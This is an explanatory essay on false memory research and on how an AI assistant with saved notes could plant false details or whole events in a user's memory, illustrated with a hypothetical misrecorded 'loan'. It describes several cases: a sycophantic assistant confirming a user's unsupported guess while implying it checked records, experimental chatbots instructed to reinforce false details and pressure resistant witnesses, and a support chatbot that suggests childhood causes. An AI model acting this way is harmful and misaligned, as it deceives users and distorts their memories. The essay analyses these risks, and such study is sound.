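Delay is the most obvious of these conditions. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues conclude in their 2025 review, *The history of an idea*, that people are more likely to accept misinformation when it comes long after the event. The delays in the experiments are short compared with those an assistant can create. In *Misinformation effects in an online sample*, 99 people watched a video of a fictional school shooting, and some received misinformation 5 to 10 days later, which made them worse at telling false statements from true ones. Applying this result to a delay of eight months is an extrapolation, but seven more months of forgetting seem unlikely to protect the user. However, Loftus and colleagues reported in 1978 that Dooling and Christiaansen had found misinformation more harmful when it came early. Dooling and Christiaansen used material about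 a famous person whom participants already knew a lot about, and nobody could explain the difference in results. The user also knows a lot about Priya, so an assistant that misdescribed the dinner in March might have done harm then too.

A weak original memory makes it harder to notice that something is wrong. Yet both Payne and colleagues and the fifty-year analysis found larger effects in experiments where the people who weren't misled remembered more. This is probably because researchers measure the effect as the difference in accuracy between people who were misled and people who weren't. If those who weren't misled have forgotten everything, misleading people can't lower accuracy much. A user who remembers nothing of the evening can't become much less accurate about it either, but they can still come to remember a loan that never happened.

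In research described in the 2025 review, people who can recall the events of their own lives in extraordinary detail accepted misinformation about as often as everyone else. Alcohol may also make people more suggestible. In one experiment, people who were drunk while watching a staged theft were more open to suggestions about it a week later, when sober, though a separate meta-analysis found no significant overall increase in wrong details after drinking.

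Peripheral details are easier to change than central ones. The traffic sign was peripheral in the 1978 slides, since the accident happened at the crosswalk. In the fourth experiment, more than half of the participants put in the correct sign when the diagram included a car at the corner, which drew attention to that spot, compared with about a third when it didn't. The subject of the quarrel is presumably central for the Priya user, so they might object to a reply that got it plainly wrong. They are less likely to question who left first or whether a loan was repaid. The assistant also mentioned the repayment in a subordinate clause ("a loan she hadn't repaid"), much as the questionnaire did with the stop sign.

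All of this affects whether the user notices a discrepancy, which is one of the main defences against misinformation, according to the 2025 review. If an inference fits what the user still remembers, there is no discrepancy to notice. For example, if they remember that the argument was about money, "loan" fits that memory, while "you argued about her new job" would not. Even noticing may not be enough, because the user can decide that their own memory is wrong.

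Noticing an obvious error doesn't seem to offer much protection against subtler ones either. In 1979 Loftus found that people rejected a blatantly wrong detail and then became more resistant to subtler ones. O'Donnell and Chan (2025) repeated that study in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, and Loftus (2025) accepts in her commentary, *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*, that neither finding held up. So a user who notices that an assistant has their birthday obviously wrong won't necessarily read the next paragraph more carefully.

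People were more susceptible to misinformation from a credible source in earlier studies cited by O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase*. The description with the shovel, for example, supposedly came from someone who had much more time to look at the slides. An assistant with saved notes is in a similar position. Users have some reason to trust it because most of its notes are well supported, but that trust would also make them less likely to question the loan. The earlier studies used human sources, so they don't show how an assistant compares with a friend.

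Finally, repeating wrong information increases its effect on memory. In their first experiment, O'Donnell and colleagues showed 267 students part of a television police drama and then gave them three interview transcripts. Students were more likely to accept a false detail if it appeared in all three transcripts than if it appeared in one, but whether the transcripts came from one witness or three made no difference. A second experiment used videos of different actresses to make the change of witness obvious, and the number of witnesses still had no effect. The researchers think that people respond to how easily a detail comes to mind and pay little attention to who supplied it.

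An assistant can easily repeat a saved note whenever Priya's name comes up. If the user moves their saved memories to a second assistant, it may mention the loan too. The experiments suggest that the second assistant's agreement would have little effect in itself, but that each further mention could make the loan more familiar.

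## Why do people take a suggested detail for their own memory?

A familiar detail does little harm as long as the person knows where they got it. If the user in the Priya example remembers that the loan came from the assistant, they can doubt it or ask Priya. Azad points out in *The Effects of Suggested Invisibility on Memory* (2014) that people who merely defer to a suggestion still know its source. Other people have forgotten the source and think they saw the thing themselves.

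*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the most influential theory of how this happens. It starts from the claim that memories aren't labelled with their source. Someone walking to a café doesn't usually think "it is ten on Saturday and I am walking to a café", so a year later they have no such thought to recall. They have to work out where a memory came from by considering what it is like.

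### What a memory is like

Memories of real events usually contain more sights, sounds and smells than memories of imagined ones, and they tend to include a place, a time and a feeling. Memories of things people imagined or reasoned out are usually less detailed and keep some trace of the mental effort. People also consider whether a memory makes sense. Azad quotes someone who decided a memory must be a fantasy because they had been too young to be a doctor.

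Most of these judgements are quick, and most are right. When a quick check doesn't give an answer, people can search their memory more deliberately. Someone who is trying to remember who told a joke at a party might think about what happened just before it, or who was in the room.

But each of these qualities can mislead. A person who reads about an event may picture it, and that picture also has sensory detail. The user in the Priya example might imagine Priya's face when the loan comes up. They really were at the harbour and did argue, so the imagined scene can include a real setting and feeling.

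The trace of mental effort may matter most with an assistant. A user who had worked out that "money" probably meant a loan might remember doing so and recognise the loan as a guess. But the assistant drew that conclusion in March and the user read only the result, so if the theory is right, the user's memory of the loan will contain no sign that it was a guess.

Plausibility is also a poor guide to where a memory came from. Azad describes an experiment by Marsh, Cook and Hicks in which people heard statements from a man and a woman. When they couldn't remember who had said something, they tended to choose the speaker who fitted the stereotype. Similarly, someone who can't remember where a suggested detail about their own evening came from may assume they remember it from being there, because that seems the most likely source.

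### Asking people for the source

If people go wrong because they check too quickly, asking them to check should help. In 1989 Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson showed people a slide of a cluttered office, then gave them a description of it that included false details for some of them. One group then ticked yes or no for whether each object on a list had been in the slide. The other group said whether each object had been in the slide, the description, both or neither. Ayers and Reder (1998), in *A theoretical review of the misinformation effect*, report that the second group was much better at telling which objects had been in the slide.

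Both groups had seen and read the same kinds of material, so the difference probably came from how they checked their memories. People can tick yes because an object feels familiar, whereas the question about its source makes them consider why it feels familiar. An ordinary chat is more like the yes/no list, since nothing in it prompts the user to ask where a detail came from.

This result has limits. *And that's the way it was?*, a thesis on eyewitness accuracy, points out that the misleading text came immediately after the slide, while real witnesses may testify years later. By then they may have forgotten the details they need for a careful check. Asking for the source doesn't always prevent the error. In a 1994 experiment that Azad describes, Zaragoza and Lane asked people whether a man had looked anxious when he checked his wristwatch. The wristwatch was a false suggestion. On a later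 test that asked for the source of each item, people who had read such a question were more likely than others to say they had seen the wristwatch.

In a stricter test in 1990, Lindsay told people that the later account was wrong, so anyone who remembered reading a detail there had a good reason to leave it out. People still reported some of the suggested details. Azad cites this among experiments showing that people can come to believe they saw a suggested detail when the two sources are hard to tell apart.

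Mistaking a suggested detail for one's own memory can be fairly rare when the test comes soon. In *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments* (Belli, Lindsay and colleagues, 1994), 72 students looked at slides and then read an account that got some details wrong, such as the brand of a jar of coffee. The researchers warned them about the errors. In a test 12 minutes after the slides, the students were asked to write down both versions where they remembered a conflict, and to write the same detail twice where the slides and the account agreed. Of the 117 responses that named a suggested detail, 11 (9.4%) gave it twice, which meant the student claimed to have seen it as well as read it. A few of those 11 may have been guesses.

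Lindsay and Johnson also had people read the misleading description before they saw the slides, instead of after. According to Ayers and Reder, the effect was nearly as large as in the usual order. This fits the idea that people answer from familiarity, because a detail can feel familiar whether they read it before or after the event. But the effect disappeared when the online experiment with the video-game crash, described earlier, used this reversed order.

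Suspicion also seems to matter. In Azad's own experiments, people watched a video of a crime and later read statements from supposed witnesses, who said that certain details had not been visible. The details had been in plain view, but people became less likely to report them. The effect vanished when many participants disbelieved the statements, and in two later experiments it was robust only among people who said they hadn't been suspicious. Suspicion may have protected people, but it may also have been a result of good memory, since those who remembered the video best were also the most likely to notice that something was wrong.

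These experiments also suggest that an assistant could weaken a true memory by denying it. If it told the user that nobody else had been at the dinner, and the user only dimly remembered a third person, they might take the faintness of the memory as proof that the assistant was right.

### Picturing it, hearing it again, telling it

Imagining an event can make people more inclined to think that it happened, an effect psychologists call imagination inflation. According to the source-monitoring framework, imagining leaves behind a mental picture that comes to mind more easily the next time, and people usually take vividness and ease as signs of a real memory. Someone who reads an assistant's account of a forgotten evening and tries hard to remember it is likely to picture it, even if the assistant doesn't ask them to imagine anything.

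A suggestion doesn't have to be vivid for people to take it for a memory. In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) told 436 people about film remakes, some of them invented, such as a version of *The Matrix* with Will Smith. Some descriptions were just two sentences of text, while others came with a clip, which for the invented films was a deepfake (a video in which AI has replaced one actor's face with another's). On average, 49% of responses counted as false memories, and the deepfakes produced no more of them than the text did. The 49% is a generous count because it includes people who said only that they had heard of the remake. They answered just after reading about it, so some may have mistaken familiarity from a few seconds earlier for an older memory.

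A detail can also feel familiar without any earlier mention. In the model of memory that Ayers and Reder favour, a concept becomes active when a person has met it recently or often, or when something related to it is active. People can tell that a concept is active but not why, so they have to guess the cause. For example, people who study a list containing "bed", "tired", "awake" and "dream" often mistakenly say later that "sleep" was on it. A user who is already thinking about Priya, money and an argument might find "loan" slightly familiar the first time they read it. Each later mention would strengthen that familiarity.

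Saying a suggested detail oneself may have a larger effect. Ayers and Reder describe a 1996 experiment by Henry Roediger and colleagues, in which people saw slides of a robbery and then read a police report that contained errors. On the first test, some questions allowed answers from either the slides or the report. Two days later, everyone had to answer from the slides alone. People who had given a suggested detail when either source was allowed gave it again 73% of the time, compared with 76% when the first test had asked only about the slides. So people who had probably known, at least some of the time, that they were quoting the report later presented its details as things they had seen. But the people who gave a detail on the first test were presumably those who remembered the report best, so saying it may not account for the whole effect.

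Frost (2000), whose work Azad summarises, asked people whether they remembered a suggested detail or just knew it. They were more likely to say they knew it after a short delay, but after a week they claimed to remember it if the detail, like the loan, added something to the event and didn't contradict what they had seen.

### How "loan" could become a recollection

In March the user types "money" and the assistant saves "loan". This doesn't affect the user's memory, because they haven't read the note. In November they read "loan" in the assistant's reply. They know the reply came from the assistant, but they may still believe it. Most of the sentence feels familiar for good reason, since "dinner", "harbour" and "left early" are close to what they typed, and "loan" appears alongside those words, stated just as confidently.

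While reading, the user tries to recall the evening and pictures Priya looking away when the loan comes up. A week later a friend asks what went wrong, and the user says, "She never paid me back." The friend has no reason to ask whether the user remembers this or read it. In December the assistant mentions the loan again while helping with a message to Priya.

By spring, the user may remember the November chat as dimly as the dinner. When they think about the dinner, they quickly picture Priya looking away, with the harbour behind her, and feel some of the old annoyance. They check the picture briefly and find nothing wrong with it, so they feel as if they remember a loan.

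Any of these steps might fail. The user could notice the mistake in November, or the friend could know about the restaurant bill. Experiments with slides, films and word lists support the individual steps to different degrees, but the full sequence is an inference from those experiments.

### Did I say that, or did the AI?

The user might also misremember the conversation and believe they told the assistant about the loan. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of confusion with 184 people. Each participant came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They worked alone on half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for the rest. When they used the chatbot, they had to paste in its text, which they could shorten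 but not add to.

About six days later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. They said whether they remembered working on each one and, if so, whether the idea and the sentence had come from them alone or with AI. The researchers estimated these rates of correct answers:

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
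| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time, a higher error rate than they would have had by guessing. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

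The test probably exaggerated this result. Participants saw the sentence again but not the original idea, and many said they judged by writing style. Anyone who recognised their own style and assumed the idea was also theirs would be right in the first row and wrong in the second. Still, people have to judge from similar evidence in ordinary life. When the user in the Priya example tells a friend, "She never paid me back", they are also putting an AI's idea into their own words.

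Zindulka and colleagues suggest that fluent AI writing could make such mistakes more likely, because people tend to take ease of reading as a sign that they wrote a text. Their experiment didn't vary fluency, so this is a conjecture. It also didn't compare the chatbot with a human partner, and people confuse their own contributions with other people's too. In an earlier study by Landau and Marsh, people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying sentences an experimenter gave them, and later misattributed much of the material.

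The participants also mistakenly said they remembered working on about 39% of the unseen sentences about a familiar problem, even though each contained a distinctive name, such as "AquaClean" for a kelp that collects plastic.

Remembering who wrote a sentence about plastic waste is very different from remembering a quarrel with a friend. The quarrel came with a voice, a place and a feeling, which should make it easier to tell from something on a screen, at least while those details last. The experiment is more informative about whether the user would remember who first mentioned the loan. A user who wrongly thinks they mentioned it first has what looks like good evidence that the loan existed, even if they can't picture anything. They might reason that they wouldn't have told the assistant about a loan that didn't exist.

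## Can a whole event that never happened be planted?

In the Priya example, the loan is a false detail in a real evening. An assistant can also record an event that never happened, for instance by treating a cancelled booking as a trip. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people can come to remember such events, usually by telling adults that an invented event happened to them as children. They call this memory implantation.

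### Lost in a shopping centre

Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published the best-known experiment on this question in 1995. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) reports that 24 students each read four short stories about their own childhoods. Three came from a relative. The researchers had invented the fourth, in which the student got lost in a mall at about age five and an elderly woman found them crying. By the end of two interviews, six of the 24 students (25%) reported remembering some or all of the invented event.

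Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated the experiment with 123 people in Ireland. It went as follows:

1. A relative, nearly always the mother, described some real events from the participant's childhood and a typical family shopping trip. The researchers excluded 63 people whose relative thought they might really have got lost in a shop.
2. The participant read four stories in an online survey, with the invented one always third, and wrote down what they remembered. One person read that they had run ahead to the sweets aisle of Dunnes Stores in Charleville, lost their mother and started crying.
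3. One to two weeks later, an interviewer discussed all four events with them on a video call. Interviewers were friendly but kept asking for more. They said that a memory might come back with more thought, mentioned small details from the story, and encouraged people to imagine what they couldn't recall.
4. After another week or two, the interviewer went through the events again. They then asked whether the participant remembered each one and, if not, whether they believed it had happened. Only after that did the participant learn that one story was false.

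Members of the research team judged from the answers whether each person had a full memory of the invented event, a partial one or none. They found at least a partial memory in 15% of people at the survey stage, 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second. At the second interview, one participant who had remembered nothing the first time described running down some stairs into a shop and meeting an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt.

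Recall of the true events also rose over the three stages, from 75% to 87%. So if someone's account gets fuller each time they return to it, that isn't good evidence that it is true.

The false memories were weaker than the true ones. People rated the clarity of the false memories at 3.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for the true ones. When they learned that one story was false, 85% correctly identified it, though many of the true events were family favourites and so were easy to rule out.

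### How many people really remembered it?

Most of the 35% had only a partial memory, which could be as little as recalling that an old lady was nice. When the interviewers asked people directly, 14% said they remembered getting lost, and another 52% said they believed it had happened but didn't remember it.

Critics had pointed to this gap for years. In *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, Brewin and Andrews (2016) also consider a third element besides belief and recollection, confidence that the recollection is accurate. They count a memory as full only if the person both recollects the event and is confident in the recollection. In the implantation studies they reviewed, an average of 47% of people had some recollection of the false event, but only 15% were likely to have a full memory.

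They also warn that people use the word "remember" loosely. In one experiment they describe, two-thirds of participants seemed to remember film of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, though no such film exists. When the researchers asked more detailed questions, 80% of those answers turned out to reflect what people believed rather than anything they could picture.

In *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* (2016), Nash, Wade and colleagues replied that false memories would be a serious problem even at a rate of 15%. They also objected to treating any figure as an upper limit, because false memories become richer and more common with each interview.

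The argument started again when Murphy and colleagues made their transcripts public. In *Lost in the Mall?* (2024), Andrews and Brewin reanalysed the transcripts of the 43 people whom the team had counted as having a false memory. They looked for six details of the invented story, such as being lost, crying and the elderly woman. On average, people clearly recalled fewer than two. The share who didn't recall being lost at all was 20% among those with a "full" memory and 58% among those with a "partial" one. About half described a real experience that resembled the story, such as getting lost somewhere else. After Andrews and Brewin excluded these people and applied stricter criteria to the rest, only about five people were left, or 4% of the original participants.

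| Who counts as having a false memory | Share of the 123 people |
|---|---|
| Anyone who said they remembered the event or believed it happened | 66% |
| Anyone with a full or partial memory, according to the research team | 35% |
| Anyone who said they remembered it | 14% |
| Anyone with a full memory, according to the research team | 8% |
| Anyone who met Andrews and Brewin's criteria | 4% |

The other side thinks the last figure is far too strict. Drouin and colleagues summarise a reply by Murphy and Ciara Greene, who point out that one of the six details was the child's age, which nobody with a full memory mentioned. The count also gives the name of the shop as much weight as being lost. Wade and colleagues argue in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025) that a false memory will naturally contain pieces of real ones, because people build memories partly from what they already know.

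Neither the 35% nor the 4% figure is very reliable. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, note that the people judging the transcripts often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, researchers usually want at least 0.7. Murphy's team reached 0.60, and Andrews and Brewin fell as low as 0.49 on some details.

For an assistant, it matters less whether a false memory borrows from a real one. Someone who really got lost on a beach, but now remembers it happening in Dunnes Stores with an old lady, has a wrong account of their childhood even if Andrews and Brewin are right that the memory isn't entirely false. An assistant's mistakes will often involve real events in this way.

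Believing that an event happened can matter even if the person doesn't remember it. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which people who came to believe they had once had a good or bad experience with a food changed what they intended to eat, whether or not they remembered the experience. The 66% may be a better guide to what people would do than the lower figures, although some people would probably say, even without prompting, that they had once got lost in a shop.

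Other people can also be too quick to conclude that someone remembers an event. Murphy and colleagues showed extracts from the second interviews to 1,006 people, without warning them that any of the events might be false. These readers thought the speaker was remembering the event in 39% of cases, while only 12% of the speakers said they were. A friend who hears about Priya's loan might likewise mistake a guess for a memory.

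### Balloon rides and crimes

Getting lost is common, so a relative could easily have forgotten it. Other researchers chose rarer events. In 2002 Kimberley Wade and colleagues pasted childhood photographs of 20 students into a picture of a hot-air balloon, which anyone could now do with an AI image editor. After three interviews, ten of the students had at least a partial memory of the ride, and four of the ten had a clear one. Researchers in Norway later did the same with a ride on a Viking ship, and eight of 20 people came to remember it. Both groups were small, but a parent is much less likely to forget a balloon ride than a few minutes when a child was lost in a shop, so these results are harder to explain as real memories.

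In 2005, Maryanne Garry and Wade found that a written description of the balloon ride produced more false memories than the doctored picture did. The deepfakes of invented film remakes, described earlier, were also no more effective than text. An assistant that only writes text therefore isn't necessarily less persuasive than one that shows pictures.

The highest rate came from an experiment that Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported in 2015. Interviewers told students that they had committed a crime between the ages of 11 and 14, and 70% of these students developed false memories of the crime. The interviewers used social pressure, long silences and claims of extra evidence. When Wade and colleagues rescored the transcripts with two established methods that separate memory from belief, the rate fell to between 26% and 30%.

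In 2017 Alan Scoboria and colleagues tried to settle such differences by scoring 423 people's reports from eight implantation studies with the same method. They found that about 30% of the people had a false memory, and another 23% accepted the event to some degree without remembering it. The false memory rate was close to half when researchers used details from the person's own life, asked them to imagine the event and didn't show a photograph. The 30% includes the 9% of people who had only partial memories. Without them, the rate is about 22%, not very far from Brewin and Andrews's 15%.

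### "You told us this happened"

In most of these experiments, people thought the false story came from a parent. An assistant more often attributes a memory to the user, with phrases like "you mentioned". *A New Method to Implant False Autobiographical Memories* (Otgaar, Moldoveanu and colleagues, 2022) tests a very similar method, which it calls blind implantation.

Students marked how often each of 20 childhood events had happened to them. One was losing their swimsuit while swimming. A week later, the students who had said this never happened received a second survey. It listed five events, including the swimsuit one, that they had supposedly said they *had* experienced. They rated how strongly they believed each event had happened and how strongly they remembered it, imagined the event, and then rated it again.

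After imagining the event, 24 of the 99 students believed they had lost their swimsuit, and another 11 seemed to remember it. Thirty added details of their own. Students were more likely to believe the event had happened if the survey said it happened once rather than repeatedly.

Some of these memories may have been real. One student described a school trip to salt lakes, where his briefs filled with water and began to slip, but he caught them in time. He may have remembered this all along but not counted it as losing his swimsuit until the second survey made him reconsider. The experiment also had no group that answered the question again without the false claim, so it is unclear how many people would have changed their answers anyway.

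Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2025), in *Trained but still tricked*, used the same method with 294 people and got a lower rate. After the first false claim, 15% believed the event had happened and 3.4% remembered it. When the researchers repeated the claim a day later, the combined share rose from about 18% to 25%. People who were less sure in the first survey that the event hadn't happened were more likely to describe it in detail by the end.

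### Memories recovered in therapy

Researchers began planting memories because of a dispute about psychotherapy. Some therapists believed that people can repress memories of childhood abuse, that the hidden memories make them ill, and that they need to recover them to heal. *False memories in forensic psychology* lists hypnosis and guided imagery among the techniques these therapists used, in sessions that could go on for years. Experimental psychologists objected that such techniques could create memories of abuse that never happened. The psychologist Aileen Oeberst told Inverse that a therapist can start this process just by saying that a patient's symptoms suggest abuse, because people who search for a memory usually find something.

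The two sides now agree on some points. Szojka and colleagues, who criticize how courts use this research, say most memory researchers accept that false memories can be implanted. Andrews and Brewin's reanalysis also indicates that some people can come to remember some of the suggested details, according to Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025). On the other side, Drouin and colleagues accept that people can forget real abuse or be unable to recall it for a time, but they say most memory experts doubt that repression is common, while many therapists and members of the public believe in it.

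The two sides still disagree about how far the experiments apply to abuse, and no researcher could ethically plant a memory of abuse to find out who is right. Szojka and colleagues argue that the experiments exaggerate the risk of false accusations. Most children can easily imagine getting lost, but those who haven't been abused have no similar story to draw on. In one experiment, children who accepted a false event were far more likely to accept getting lost than having had an enema. Victims also often stay silent, and by one estimate half of those in substantiated cases deny the abuse at first. Wade and colleagues reply that real cases can involve stronger pressure than any laboratory uses.

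This dispute is relevant to chatbots that people use for emotional support. Suppose a user describes anxiety they can't explain and asks what might have caused it. The chatbot suggests something in their childhood and asks them to picture the house they lived in. It saves the suggestion and brings it up again the following week. These are the main steps of the therapy that experimental psychologists objected to, and they can happen without anyone intending harm. A chatbot could also do harm by telling someone with a true memory of abuse that such memories are often false. As described earlier, people can stop believing in things they really did when somebody disputes them.

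### Undoing a planted memory

In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (2021), Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues planted false memories and then tried to remove them. The parents of 52 people helped identify plausible events that hadn't happened, such as running away or being in a car accident. In one group, interviewers were friendly and said the events came from the parents. In the other, they also used guided imagery, encouraged any detail and urged people to try harder. By the third interview, 27% of the first group and 56% of the second reported a false memory.

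In two further sessions, the interviewers explained that false memories exist and that people can mistake a photograph or a family story for their own memory, but didn't say which events were false. The rates fell back to their first-interview levels of about 15% and 25%, and memories of true events were less affected. A year later, after the researchers had revealed the truth, the rate was 5%.

Belief faded more slowly. *Unringing the bell* (Greene, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 60% of the people in Oeberst's high-pressure group still accepted that the false event had happened after the two explanations. About a quarter still accepted or remembered it after a year.

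Greene and colleagues tried a more direct approach with the 123 people from the shopping-centre experiment, telling them plainly that the researchers had made up the story. The share who believed the event had happened fell at once from 52% to 7%. The share who said they remembered it fell only from 14% to 11%, and reached 6% three days later. Of the 13 people who still remembered the event straight after hearing the truth, nine no longer believed it had happened. Clear, easily recalled memories were the most likely to persist. One participant who still felt the event was real thought this was because "we've spent so much time talking about this memory".

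A correction probably needs to identify the false event. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, found that false memories of invented COVID-19 news declined within a week of a detailed correction. They note that a general statement about misinformation usually isn't enough.

It may be harder to undo a memory when people think they were its source. Bücken and colleagues gave half of their participants an explanation like Oeberst's, along with exercises in telling apart things they had seen, heard about and imagined. The other half learned about musical instruments and played Tetris. Afterwards, about 25% of each group still believed in or remembered the false event. The researchers suggest that people found the event more convincing because they thought they had reported it themselves. The exercises may also have been too easy or too numerous to help.

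In everyday life, there is usually no researcher to explain what happened. *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them* reports that people who stopped believing a memory had believed it for about nine years on average.

### How an assistant resembles the interviewers

An assistant with stored notes has several of the interviewers' advantages. It usually mentions a false event alongside true ones, and its notes contain the names of the user's friends and the places they go, much as the researchers knew about Dunnes Stores. Users have reason to trust it, especially when it presents the information as something they supplied. It can also bring up a subject far more often than the three times in the shopping-centre experiment.

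Conversations with an assistant usually lack other parts of the procedure. An assistant answering a question about last spring doesn't normally ask the user to close their eyes and imagine it, though one used for journaling or emotional support might. The user can sometimes look up what they originally wrote, which the participants couldn't. None of these experiments used an AI assistant's memory feature, so we can't use their percentages to estimate how many users would come to remember a false event.

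The age of the event probably matters too. The participants were told about events from early childhood, and nobody is surprised to have forgotten a shopping trip at five. A user who reads "You went to Singapore in July 2026" a few months later will know that they didn't, because people don't forget a trip like that so quickly. They would be less certain about a lunch. If Priya cancelled one in February and the assistant recorded only the plan, the user might accept by November that they had met, and then picture the restaurant where they usually go. The researchers told all their participants the truth within weeks, but nobody would correct the mistake about the lunch unless the user or Priya noticed it.

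## What have experiments with AI systems found?

Since 2024, researchers have published at least four experiments in which people see or read something and then receive false details about it through an AI system. Three come from one group at the MIT Media Lab, with Elizabeth Loftus as a co-author. The fourth comes from Georgetown University and the University of Washington. All four closely follow the older misinformation experiments, except that the false details arrive in a chatbot's replies, an AI-written summary or an AI-edited picture.

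### A robbery and a police chatbot

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery at a shop. The video was two and a half minutes long, and participants could not pause it. Everyone then played Pac-Man for a few minutes, and 50 people took the memory test without receiving any more information about the robbery.

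The other 150 first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Another mentioned "the robber with the tattoo", although none of the robbers had a tattoo. A third of these people answered on an online form. Another third typed their answers to an "AI police chatbot" that followed a script and didn't react to what they wrote. The rest typed their answers to a chatbot running on GPT-4, which commented on what they wrote.

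The researchers had instructed this last chatbot to reinforce the false details. When someone accepted one, the chatbot called it "in line with the evidence" or something similar, and usually elaborated. For example, one person agreed that there was a camera where the robbers dropped off the car. The chatbot confirmed this, added that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle and perhaps the robbers' faces, and praised the person's attention to detail.

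The chatbot also pressured people who resisted. One participant wrote that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot answered that this did not match "the records we have", but that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. On the later test, this participant reported seeing a tattoo.

The test had 25 questions, such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?", which people answered on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). For questions about the five false details, the researchers counted any answer above 4 as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 people answered the same questions.

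| Group | False details accepted, same day | A week later | Above control, same day | Above control, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (no questions before the test) | 10.8% | 20.4% | | |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |

These percentages are shares of the false details. The 36.4% means people who used the generative chatbot accepted an average of 1.8 of the five. The share of people with at least one false memory could be quite different. A hesitant 5 on the scale also counts the same as a firm 7, so the figures combine people who vaguely believed in the car with people who could picture it.

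Chan and colleagues conclude that the false memories from the generative chatbot lasted, because that group's total hardly changed in a week. But the total nearly doubled in the control group, which nobody had misled. Its members had presumably forgotten more of the video by then, and the first test's questions about a car and a tattoo may have worked as suggestions. Whatever raised the control group's total probably affected the other groups too, so the last two columns are a better measure of the chatbot's effect. By that measure, the effect shrank by more than a third in a week. The generative chatbot's group still had reliably more false memories than the control group, but no longer reliably more than the people who had filled in a form or used the scripted chatbot.

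The paper also reports that people who used the generative chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group. I would not put much weight on this, because a group that accepts more false details will score higher on the paper's confidence scale even if nobody in it feels surer. The scale ran from 0 to 3, and any detail a person accepted scored at least 1. The control group averaged 0.475, so its average must include zeros for cases with no false memory.

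### What the chatbot's comments added

The difference between the online form (21.6%) and the scripted chatbot (26.8%) could be due to chance, so there is no good evidence here that people are more suggestible just because a chatbot asks the question. On the day, the comments raised the scripted chatbot's figure by about ten percentage points.

Those ten points may reflect repetition as well as agreement, because the comments also repeated the false details. People who filled in the form read about the car once, while the participant who agreed about the camera read about it once in the question and twice more in the reply. O'Donnell and colleagues found with their interview transcripts that repetition alone strengthens a suggestion. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a chatbot that repeated the detail without endorsing it. They would also have needed a GPT-4 chatbot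 with no instruction to mislead, to learn how often it would confirm a car that wasn't there.

But agreement probably does matter. Chan and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Maria Zaragoza and others in which interviewers pushed witnesses to invent answers and then confirmed some of them. The confirmation made witnesses more likely to later remember their invented answers as real.

Commercial assistants aren't instructed to mislead their users, but they tend to agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose the user in the Priya example makes a guess in November: "I think I lent her the money in January." If the assistant replies, "Yes, that fits with what you told me in March," it confirms the guess much as the police chatbot did, even though nothing in the note from March supports a date. Mentioning March also makes the assistant sound as though it has checked a record.

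### Talking about an article or reading a summary

The MIT group's next chatbot experiment compared conversation with plain text. For *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people, in five groups of 36, read news-style material on subjects such as a shoplifting case in Britain. One group did nothing further before the test. Two groups read an AI-written summary, which was honest for one group and misleading for the other. The last two discussed the material with a chatbot, which was honest for one group and instructed to slip in false information for the other. Five of the 15 test questions concerned the false information.

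People who talked with the misleading chatbot had the most false memories, about 2.9 times as many as the control group, who had done nothing further. People who read the misleading summary had only slightly more than the control group, and according to PsyPost, a site that reports on psychology research, the difference was too small to rule out chance. The paper's abstract includes the increase but not this caveat. With 36 people in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so this result is weak evidence that misleading summaries are harmless.

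A conversation may have a larger effect than a summary for several reasons. People have to answer the chatbot, so they probably think about the false detail for longer. They may also put it into their own words, as the participants did in Roediger's experiment with the police report. And a chatbot can repeat a detail that a summary would usually mention only once. The comparison doesn't show which of these mattered.

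The misleading chatbot seems to have affected true memories as well. People who had used it were less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest groups were. According to Pataranutaporn, quoted in a Deccan Herald column, people who received misleading summaries or chats also retained less of the real information. In the robbery experiment, however, confidence in true memories was about the same in every group. This may be because people had seen the robbery but only read the articles, and things one has only read may be easier to doubt.

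If the difference between chatting and reading holds up, it matters how users find out what an assistant remembers. For example, if an assistant has saved a false note that a user "fell out with Priya over a loan", the user would be at greater risk of misremembering after spending ten minutes asking the assistant what went wrong that spring than after reading the note on a page of saved memories.

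### The stop sign again

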